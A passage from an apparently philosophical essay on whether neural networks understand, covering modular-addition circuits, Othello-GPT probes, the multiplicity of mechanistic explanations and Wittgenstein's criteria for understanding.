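The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. For all pairs with the same sum, the halfway points lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by checking which slice of the circle the halfway point falls in. The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easier for this kind of network to compute. For each k, the Pizza's score is

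|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor in the Pizza's score is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, not on their sum. On the seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 both make 2. With k = 1 and k = 2, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 2.00 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 1.52 for the first pair and 1.12 for the second. The Pizza fails completely for numbers directly opposite each other on a circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

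Networks that use the Pizza make up for this by combining several circles that have different weak spots. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one such network to a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, and the complete network got all of them right. A Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

By Beckmann and Queloz's premise, both networks seem to understand modular addition, since they give the same answers and each has replaced a list of sums with a general procedure. People use different methods too, and someone who adds on an abacus may understand addition as well as someone who adds on paper. But if understanding increases with unification, the Clock network understands more, because it treats all pairs with the same sum alike. The Pizza network handles some of those pairs badly on each circle and relies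 on the other circles to correct the errors.

This comparison assumes that the networks use different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons has its own frequency and narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. If they are right, whether the two networks have grasped one principle or two depends on how detailed the description is.

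Other networks are harder to judge. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 percent of the one-layer networks in their main experiments arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the rest also added perfectly, using lines or more complicated curves that the researchers left for later study. Until someone works out how those networks add, we can't tell whether they have a unifying principle, so the second step of the argument remains unresolved for them.

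### Parallel mechanisms

In large language models, a principled circuit rarely works alone. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92 while others compute its final digits, and together they give 95. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name separately makes basketball more likely. Similarly, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin runs alongside the route through Texas.

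Beckmann and Queloz call this "parallel mechanisms". A later version of their paper calls it a "motley mix", because the mechanisms differ so much in quality. Some reproduce memorised text, some rely on accidental correlations, and some implement general rules. Beckmann and Queloz cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who partly separated these mechanisms by removing the weights whose average effect on the model's loss over many inputs was small. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

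A crude mechanism can also override a good one. Researchers found a circuit that correctly assesses an argument's form, but other mechanisms respond to how plausible the argument sounds. As a result, the model is less likely to conclude that some apples are institutions, even when this follows from the premises that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

Finding a principled circuit therefore doesn't show that a model understands what it is doing whenever it performs the task. Beckmann and Queloz agree that a model doesn't understand when it relies only on memorised answers or shallow shortcuts, but they find it harder to judge cases where it combines these with a principled circuit. People also rely on shortcuts. However, Beckmann and Queloz think that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot, and that this is part of what makes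 someone's understanding trustworthy. A model may be right only because its mix of mechanisms happened to produce the correct answer, so its success doesn't justify the same trust.

### Criteria that give other verdicts

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for comparing accounts of understanding without endorsing any of them. They imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws and gets 76 percent, because it ignores air resistance. The fictional Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time.

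Dr Decode holds a *model-based* account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal properties, while Dr Benchmark holds an *ability-based* account, on which it consists in performance. The same test score or circuit can therefore play different roles in the two accounts. Dr Benchmark treats performance as at least part of understanding, whereas Dr Decode treats it as only indirect evidence of the internal properties. Either account can add requirements about the system's history or conscious experience.

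Beckmann and Queloz's account is mainly model-based, and an ability-based account would sometimes disagree with it. At epoch 9,000, the circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network had largely formed, but the network still did badly on unseen pairs. A model-based account could already credit the network with some understanding of modular addition, whereas an ability-based account would not. A table listing all 12,769 answers never makes a mistake, but it contains no unifying principle. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ability-based account can tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION by testing them on times that are not in LOOK-UP's table. The addition table can't be tested this way because it covers every possible pair.

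An ability-based account could still reject the table by requiring more than addition modulo 113. Chen and colleagues insist that any claim about understanding should specify both the system and what it is supposed to understand. If the target is addition in general, Nanda and colleagues' network also fails, since it cannot add modulo 100 or without a modulus. Beckmann and Queloz's verdict is much more plausible for addition modulo 113 than for addition in general.

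Chen and colleagues also describe a common objection to model-based accounts, that the right internal properties may have no effect. We might hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they often misapply it, even if their brain encodes it. Something similar happens when judgements of plausibility overrule the circuit for assessing arguments. Beckmann and Queloz's examples of parallel mechanisms thus give their critics a reason to add a performance requirement.

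Whether the bridge feature counts as understanding could depend on how the model came to be connected to the bridge. Some philosophers accept an indirect connection through the people who wrote the training texts. Others require contact through perception and action, or an intention to communicate. Under these stricter requirements, the model would not understand what the bridge is, however well its features were connected to one another.

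### Whether unifying cases is enough

One objection to the first step of the argument is that a program can compress data without understanding it. A program such as ZIP shortens a file by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. In the addition table modulo 113, each row is the row above shifted by one place, so ZIP could shorten the table considerably. It would have exploited what the rows have in common, but hardly anyone would say it understood addition.

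The most natural reply is that ZIP can restore only what it was given. If someone compresses 30 percent of the table, ZIP can restore that 30 percent, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network worked out the rest. Beckmann and Queloz can use this reply, because they value unification partly for the new cases it enables a system to handle. But the reply assumes that understanding requires ability. Wilkenfeld's "Understanding as compression", which Chen and colleagues mention, combines internal representations with what a system can do with them. Such a mixed view excludes ZIP, but it also gives up the idea that unification is enough for understanding.

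Another reply is that ZIP makes the wrong kind of connection. It records that one stretch of a file matches another, while the Clock circuit computes how the answer depends on the two inputs. Chen and colleagues point to the same difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION. This reply keeps the account model-based, but it requires a way to tell which connections count toward understanding. The obvious answer is that they must be explanatory. However, as the pocket calculator example showed, it is hard to say when a system has an explanation and when it merely follows a rule.

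One could also accept that ZIP understands the table very slightly. Most accounts allow understanding to come in degrees, and on one model-based view it is deeper when it includes more fundamental principles, such as Newton's laws rather than Kepler's. But "understands" would then no longer separate the systems worth relying on from the others. The doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis would have to ask what the model understands and how much.

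A stricter critic would say that neither ZIP nor the addition network understands. Chen and colleagues report the philosopher James Woodward's view that grasping how things are connected means being able to say what would happen if they were different. Someone who understands addition on a 113-hour clock can work out what would change if the clock had 100 hours. The network cannot, because the modulus is built into its weights rather than given as an input. Beckmann and Queloz answer by distinguishing *crystallised* understanding, which a network acquires in training and then applies unchanged, from *fluid* understanding, which would let it find a new principle for a new kind of problem. They consider the first a real form of understanding. The critic can reply that the ability to cope with such changes is what distinguishes grasping a rule from merely having one. Both sides already agree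 about what the circuit computes and what it cannot do, so further experiments on this network would not narrow their disagreement.

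## The same network under different descriptions

A *description* here is the set of variables someone chooses for stating what a network's activations encode. Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, is the best-known case in which a new description changed the result. Beckmann and Queloz claim that the network understands the board, mostly on the evidence of simple probes for "mine" and "yours", so their claim also depends on the choice of description.

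### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of moves, with an arbitrary code for each square, and the training data did not include the rules or mention a board. After training, the next move the model predicted as most likely was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before.

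Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, was wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 percent error rate on an untrained network. The probe with the 1.7 percent error rate mentioned earlier had a hidden layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that any inner board did not have a simple linear form.

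In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each occupied square "mine" if the disc belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

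| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues (%) | Nanda and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| With one hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6 |

On a board of 64 squares, 75 percent accuracy means 16 mistakes per board, while 99.6 percent accuracy means about one mistake in every four boards.

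### Why a linear probe misses the colour

Let c be the colour of a disc (+1 for black, −1 for white), m its ownership (+1 for mine, −1 for yours), and t the turn (+1 if Black is about to move, −1 if White is). A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn, so

c = m × t.

| Turn t | Ownership m | Colour c |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (Black) | +1 (mine) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (Black) | −1 (yours) | −1 (white) |
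| −1 (White) | +1 (mine) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (White) | −1 (yours) | +1 (black) |

Suppose that the activations have one direction for m and another for t, but none for their product. A linear probe can then estimate the colour only as am + bt + k, where training sets the numbers a, b and k. If m and t are balanced and independent, the four rows are equally common, and m, t and m × t each average zero. The colour is then uncorrelated with ownership, because c × m = t, and with the turn, because c × t = m. All the cross terms in the probe's squared error disappear, which leaves

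average of (c − am − bt − k)² = 1 + a² + b² + k².

The error is smallest when a, b and k are all zero, so the trained probe's output doesn't depend on the activation. The real probes minimised a different loss, but they fail because of the same symmetry. Even with weights chosen by hand, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four rows correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four because it can compute absolute values, and c = |m + t| − 1 in every row.

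This explains why the linear probes scored as they did. About 53 percent of the squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76 percent of the time, which is close to both results for linear colour probes. In real games, "mine" and "yours" are only roughly balanced. The player who has just moved has captured at least one disc, so "yours" is probably a little more common than "mine", which would let a linear probe guess colours slightly better than chance.

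Algebraically, ownership is no simpler than colour. Since m = c × t, a linear probe for ownership would fail in the same way on a network with directions for colour and turn. The difference in how well the two probes work is therefore a discovery about Othello-GPT, but it also depends on which positions the researchers test. If they used only positions with Black to move, "mine" and "black" would coincide, and a linear probe for black would work almost perfectly.

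### Whether Othello-GPT represents colour

The activations carry information about colour, since a probe with a hidden layer recovers it. To represent colour, the network must also use that information. Li and colleagues tested this by altering activations until their colour probe reported a different disc on one square. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change by adding a direction for "mine" or "yours". Errors were moves the network wrongly included or left out, judged by the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without intervention, 0.12 after editing with the colour probe, and 0.10 after adding an ownership direction.

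Both descriptions pass this test because, while it is Black's turn, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning one of "my" discs into one of "yours". To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the network's record of whose turn it is without changing who owns each disc. Every disc would then change colour, but the legal moves should stay the same, because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls ownership the more natural choice for this reason.

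Other evidence also favours ownership. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between moves, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a test for a second copy of the board. A linear probe for the state of each square was 99.4 percent accurate. After the researchers removed the directions it used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33 percent, the rate expected from guessing among three options. The network therefore seems to have no second linear copy, though the test does not rule out a non-linear one.

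If a network must use information in order to represent it, the best-supported answer is that Othello-GPT represents ownership and merely carries information about colour. If any recoverable property counts as represented, it represents both. Nanda and colleagues suggest more generally that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They say black and white seemed the obvious labels because people see coloured discs, and the first probes reflected that preconception. They also imagine a neuron in a model of physics whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

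Ownership need not be the last word either. The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. As a list, these directions do not show that "D4 is mine" and "E5 is mine" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. For every position it turns the activation into a table of numbers B, and scores each combination as

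score(square, state) = rᵀBf.

This probe was also about 99 percent accurate, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Interventions based on it produced almost no errors, and Lee and colleagues could recover the older linear directions from its parameters. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, but if understanding is a grasp of connections, the factored description is better evidence for it, because it shows squares and states combining in a regular way.

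Which board the network represents is partly a matter of convention. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the link between each move's code and a particular square as one of the principles that connect the network to the game. If someone rotated the board by half a turn, so that C5 became F4, every legal game would still be legal. The training games therefore cannot determine which of the two boards the network represents, and a researcher who ignored the codes' official meanings could use either one.

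### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can disagree about how a network computes its answer as well as what its activations encode. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. This conflicts with the obvious account, in which the network works out the board and then the legal moves. Editing the encoded board still changes its late moves as expected, so they suggest that the network has several circuits for the task.

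In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can fit one network perfectly, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is the same as the colour problem, where a disc is white when exactly one of m and t is +1.

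Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. They then asked which logical operation each neuron in these circuits might be carrying out. A single neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", but "and" if the cut-off is 1.5. Méloux and colleagues kept only readings that fitted the neurons before and after, which still left an average of 536 for each circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

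They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for each inside the network. An algorithm counted as a match only if changing one of its variables always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms matched, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

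Perhaps many of these explanations describe one mechanism in different words. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model reads something like "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Anna". Mahale ran a standard circuit-finding tool with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises and how many components contribute. About half the combinations produced a circuit, and 73 percent of pairs of these circuits produced different statements. The most common statement (41 percent) was that the behaviour arises in many components in early layers, and the next (28 percent) was that it arises in a few components in late layers.

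Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by whether they lay in early, middle or late layers, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38 percent of the time, so the tool finds something. But the circuits did not behave alike when tested, which counts against the idea that they are one mechanism described in different words. Mahale studied one model on one task and leaves open whether larger models have the same problem.

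### Matching any network to any algorithm

The number of possible explanations becomes unlimited if researchers may translate activations into variables however they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), using a standard test for whether a network implements an algorithm. In one task, the network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm computes "left pair matches" and "right pair matches", then compares the two.

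The test swaps part of one computation into another. Suppose the first input is (A, A) and (B, C). The left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no". In a second input, the left pair is (D, E), which does not match. If the algorithm processes the first input but takes its value for "left pair matches" from the second, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher makes the same swap in the network, using a map between that variable and part of the activations. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", the swap is a success. The proportion of successes over many swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

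Sutter and colleagues proved that, if there is no limit on the map, this test cannot distinguish one algorithm from another. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
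- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task perfectly matches every such network. Each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map can supply an activation that leads to the required output. Similarly, in the earlier Othello example, a powerful probe could work out the board from a list of moves alone.

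The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task, but the experiments included some. On the task with pairs, a complicated map reached more than 80 percent accuracy with an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task with Anna and Ben. Their algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appeared. A non-linear map matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once a model had been fully trained. If every map were acceptable, we would have as much reason to say that a language model with random weights uses this algorithm as to say that one that had learned the task does.

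The experiments also showed limits. Accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the map. On the task with pairs, no map did much better than 50 percent at matching an algorithm that copied the first object and computed the answer from it. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for this. So a map that exists in theory may be very hard to find, and one that researchers do find may work only on familiar inputs.

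### Putnam, Newman and Kripke

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this theorem to Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument, which concluded that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a machine that steps through a fixed set of states). For example, a machine might alternate between states A and B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, p1, p2, p3 and p4. If we define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does. Physical laws take the rock from each state to the next, so one can even say that its being in A causes it to be in B.

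The usual reply is that implementation requires more than matching one actual sequence of states, because the rock must also do what the machine would have done in another state. Chalmers added that if the machine's state has several components, each should correspond to a separate part of the physical system. These conditions exclude the rock, but the swaps in the interchange test also test what would have happened otherwise, and each variable has its own part of the translated activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument.

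Max Newman made a related objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. On that view, people know that things stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what the things or relations are like. Newman's argument has three steps:

1. Take any pattern of relations among n things, such as the pattern of neighbouring squares on an Othello board, where n is 64.
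2. Take any other collection of n things, such as 64 coins in a jar, and pair each coin with a square.
3. Call two coins "neighbours" if their squares are neighbours. The coins now have exactly the structure of the board.

So the claim that some relation gives the coins this structure means only that there are enough coins. The same objection applies to the claim that a network's states mirror the board. If any relation between states may stand for "next to", the claim is almost empty. It is much more informative if the researcher specifies the relation in advance. Beckmann and Queloz do this when they note that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, since closeness in activation space is not a relation invented to fit the board.

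Saul Kripke raised a problem about rules in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. Her earlier answers fit both rules. She could say she meant to count out two heaps and count them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She could also point out that she is disposed to answer 125. But people are disposed to make mistakes too, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the one she ought to give. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about her settles which rule she was following.

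The corresponding problem for a network is deciding what counts as an error, for example whether the bridge feature's responses to other suspension bridges are errors. Geiger and colleagues describe the same problem for algorithms. If a network implements an algorithm except that it gives the wrong answer to one input, it exactly implements a different algorithm for which that answer is right. Calling the answer an error means choosing the first algorithm as the description of the network, even though the second is more accurate.

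### Which descriptions to allow

Most replies try to exclude the strange descriptions without excluding the useful ones. One way is to restrict the map, for example by allowing only linear maps. This limit is reasonable if later parts of the network can easily read linear directions. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with pairs, no group of neurons corresponded directly to "left pair matches", but rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal the variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much a linear map may stretch the activations, so that it cannot amplify a faint trace into a clear signal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under intervention does not show where in the network each variable is, and discusses a stricter standard that requires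 a separate block of the network for each variable.

These restrictions are risky because some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that repeat sequences of symbols and encode each symbol's position in the size of a vector. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss such a code. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because without the linear limit researchers can find whatever they look for.

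Simplicity is another possible standard. "Plus" is simpler than "quus", and a map that needs a large network of its own is more complicated than a rotation. But simplicity depends on the vocabulary. Someone who started with "quus" would need an exception to define "plus", just as one can define colour and ownership in terms of each other. A partial answer is to measure simplicity by what the network has to compute. By that measure, ownership is simpler than colour in Othello-GPT, and the circuit for modular addition has no special branch for large numbers. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, since many explanations of their small networks were about equally simple, and they ask whether one more neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

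Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm for which some suitable map exists, but they deny that every such claim explains something. Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does it by judging each pair and comparing the results, she should also be able to do it with arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, the explanation was wrong or too general. The maps that broke down on new names failed this kind of test. The linear directions for ownership passed a version of it, because they worked on positions that weren't used to fit the probe.

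The philosophical version of the problem remains, because every test is finite. A stranger property could match ownership on every position tested so far and differ on the next. But the same is true of every scientific generalisation, and researchers do not usually conclude that there is no fact about what they study. Someone convinced by Kripke's argument will reply that the problem is worse for meaning, because a representation has to determine what would be correct even where the network goes wrong.

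Writing about explanation in interpretability in 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed a standard called *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They argue that this is possible because a trained network already contains an implicit explanation that researchers can extract. The standard excludes an account that gets the right moves through steps the network never takes. But researchers have to translate the intermediate activations before comparing them with an explanation's steps, so the standard still needs to limit which translations are allowed. It also does not guarantee that only one explanation will qualify, since the 192 directions and the factored description of Othello-GPT both track its intermediate states closely.

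Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers need to settle on a single explanation of a network. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to control a network may be equally happy with two explanations that both work. Mahale considers the harder case of a company that must file an explanation of its system with a regulator. The filing is not much use if two competent analysts would file contradictory accounts.

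### Real patterns and convenient glosses

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" offers a way to accept several descriptions without treating them all as arbitrary. For Dennett, data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, even if the description has exceptions. One person might choose a very simple rule that is wrong 10 percent of the time, while another prefers a longer rule that is wrong 1 percent of the time. They have chosen different trade-offs between effort and accuracy, but how well each rule predicts doesn't depend on their preferences.

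Othello-GPT's inner board is a real pattern by this standard. After an intervention, someone who ignores the board and expects the network to continue as before will make 2.72 errors per position, while someone who predicts from the edited ownership of each disc will make 0.10. Disc colour is also a real pattern, since predicting from it gives 0.12 errors, but using it requires a more complicated probe. The perfect match between a random language model and the name-order algorithm is a much poorer candidate, because the length of the map counts as part of the description and the map's predictions fail when the names change.

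On this view, the choice to describe the board by ownership or by colour depends on one's purposes, but the claim that the network has an inner board is empirical. This would suit Beckmann and Queloz, who need the board to be more than a way of talking. It would also allow a claim about understanding to rest on a description that someone chose, as long as the description predicts enough.

Frances Egan, another philosopher, gives content a smaller role. She thinks a computational theory of a system should state which mathematical function the system computes and how that function helps it succeed in its normal surroundings. She considers any description of what the internal states are about to be a gloss that researchers add for their own purposes. For example, part of the visual system might compute a certain function of light intensities. Researchers call it an edge detector because sharp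 changes in intensity usually come from the edges of objects. If those changes usually came from shadows instead, the same part would compute the same function, but researchers would call it a shadow detector.

For Othello-GPT, the theory would list the operations on vectors that turn codes for earlier moves into scores for the next move. "Square", "disc" and "mine" would belong to the gloss. These words connect the operations to a game people know, which helps explain why the operations produce legal moves. An engineer displaying the game on a screen would need to know which discs were black, and could reasonably prefer a gloss that used colour. Egan does not think this makes the internal states unreal or every gloss equally good, but on her account no further fact about the network would make "mine" the content of a state for every purpose.

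Dennett and Egan could agree on every probe and intervention described above. They disagree about whether success at prediction is enough for the network to really represent the board, or whether "the board" is the researchers' own label for a computation. Rudolf Carnap would probably have treated this as a choice between frameworks. Someone with Dennett's view can object that the choice is constrained, because researchers would soon drop a label that predicted nothing. Egan could accept that and still say that researchers keep the label because it helps them explain the network.

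## Understanding as an ability and what internals can add

The choice of description matters less if understanding is not an internal state. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued for something close to this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In §§143–171 he asks what makes it right to say that someone understands, and he keeps returning to what the person can do and in what circumstances. Beckmann and Queloz take the phrase "seeing connections" from §122 of the same book, where Wittgenstein discusses how philosophers can get an overview of the way people use words.

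### The pupil and the series

Wittgenstein describes a teacher who wants a pupil to write out the numbers in order. The pupil copies them, then tries by himself. If he writes digits at random, the lesson can go no further. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, the teacher will be tempted to say that he has misunderstood, though Wittgenstein sees no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. If the pupil eventually gets it right, Wittgenstein thinks nobody can state how far he must continue before the teacher can say that he has mastered the system.

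A natural reply is that the pupil's understanding is a state that produces the correct answers, and that writing out numbers only applies it. Wittgenstein suspects that people who say this are imagining something like an algebraic formula from which the series follows. But the pupil could apply a formula in more than one way, so having it in mind does not determine what he should write next. How he uses the formula is still a criterion of whether he has understood. Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" grew out of these passages.

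In another example, someone watches a series being written, 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and says he can go on. He may have found that the formula n² + n − 1 fits, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or simply felt that it was easy and continued it. Wittgenstein denies that any of these events is the understanding, because the formula could occur to someone who did not understand it. He also asks why, even if one process took place in every case, that process should be the understanding. "Try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all," he advises. The person is entitled to say "I can go on" because of the circumstances in which the formula occurred to him, such as having learned algebra.

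The argument applies less well to the network that learned modular addition. A formula in someone's mind does nothing until the person applies it, whereas the network's circuit produces the answers. Wittgenstein considers this kind of state, which he calls a disposition of a mental apparatus, perhaps the brain. He objects that anyone who speaks of such a state ought to have two criteria for it, one based on what the apparatus does and one on how it is built. People who say that a child knows the alphabet have only the first. Researchers who study a small network can have both, so the objection is weaker against them.

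### The first word the machine read

Wittgenstein then discusses reading, by which he means only turning print into speech, with or without understanding it. He imagines a teacher training people or other creatures to serve as reading machines. Early in the training, a pupil happens to make the right sound for a word. A bystander says he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. Later the pupil gets word after word right, and the teacher says he can now read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first unless someone stipulates an answer, such as the first word in the first run of fifty correct ones, because the pupil's behaviour changed over a period and there is no further fact about a single word.

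The question of when reading began would make sense for a machine that turned marks into sounds, as a pianola does. We could say that it began to read when someone connected certain wires. Wittgenstein expects the reply that the pupil is no different, and that if we knew more about the brain, we could see when the "reading connexion" was made. He asks how we know that there must be such a connection, and suggests that we may believe it only because we find that form of explanation convincing.

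A neural network resembles the pupil in that it learns by correction, without having the rule built in, and the pianola in that researchers can inspect its connections. In a network trained on modular addition, they found that the circuit formed gradually over about 8,000 epochs, so even with full inspection someone must still stipulate which sum was the first it understood. Inspection does help with the teacher's other problem, telling whether a correct answer was an accident. If the network gets an unseen sum right before the circuit has begun to form, researchers can call that an accident without testing it on fifty more.

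### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein, in *The Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, distinguishes two ways of answering "How do you know?" Suppose medicine defines angina, meaning a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor asked how she knows a patient has angina could cite the bacillus, which is the *criterion* because it is what counts as having angina, or only an inflamed throat, which is a *symptom* because experience has shown that it goes with angina.

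If performance in the right circumstances is the criterion of understanding, a feature or circuit is at best a symptom of it. Researchers must first use performance to identify which systems understand, and only then can they discover what those systems have in common inside. When internal evidence conflicts with performance, they should go by performance. For example, nobody would conclude from a brain scan that a woman who reads Russian newspapers aloud all day cannot read Russian.

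But Wittgenstein's own example shows that this order can change. The bacillus is the criterion, even though it is hidden and the sore throat is in plain view. People presumably talked about bad throats long before anyone had a microscope. Wittgenstein also says that when people are asked which phenomenon is the defining one, they can often answer only by making an arbitrary decision. So the claim that internals are at best symptoms describes how people use "understand" now. If researchers found an internal structure that very reliably accompanied competent performance, they might begin to treat it as the criterion, as doctors did with the bacillus.

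### Criteria that change with the practice

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, applies Wittgenstein's view to generative AI. On this view, understanding is the ability to do something in the right way, and what counts as the right way depends on who is being judged and for what purpose. A high-school student, a civil engineer and a professor of mathematics must each be able to do different things to count as understanding calculus. People can also understand something completely, hardly at all, or well for a four-year-old. Stokhof calls understanding a "travelling concept" because people carry the word from one practice to another while its criteria change.

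He also thinks understanding is one of many connected abilities. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and ought to stay in bed. The watch responds to the time and nothing else that matters, so he does not count the reminder as a sign of understanding. Similarly, we would not say that someone understood Pythagoras's theorem if they could pick the formula from a list but not use it in a calculation. A written test works for people because training has usually connected the verbal answer with the ability to act.

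Stokhof concludes from this that it makes little sense to identify understanding with having a particular type of representation. Representations are always involved in some way, but many kinds might do, and people ascribe understanding on many kinds of evidence. This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Shifting criteria show that no single structure could be what everyone means by "understanding calculus". But once a practice has fixed its criteria, it may still be true that only systems with a certain internal organisation can meet them. Similarly, a footbridge and a railway bridge have different requirements, but whether each meets them depends on its structure.

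Stokhof thinks that chatbots do not understand language as people do, because human practices combine speech with bodily action. He says that calling what chatbots do "understanding language" is "forking the concept". If a robot could both talk and act, a single concept might cover both it and people, but he leaves this open because a machine might do the same things as a person in a radically different way. For example, a letter and a silent embrace can both console a friend, but it is not obvious that they are the same action.

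### Passing the exam

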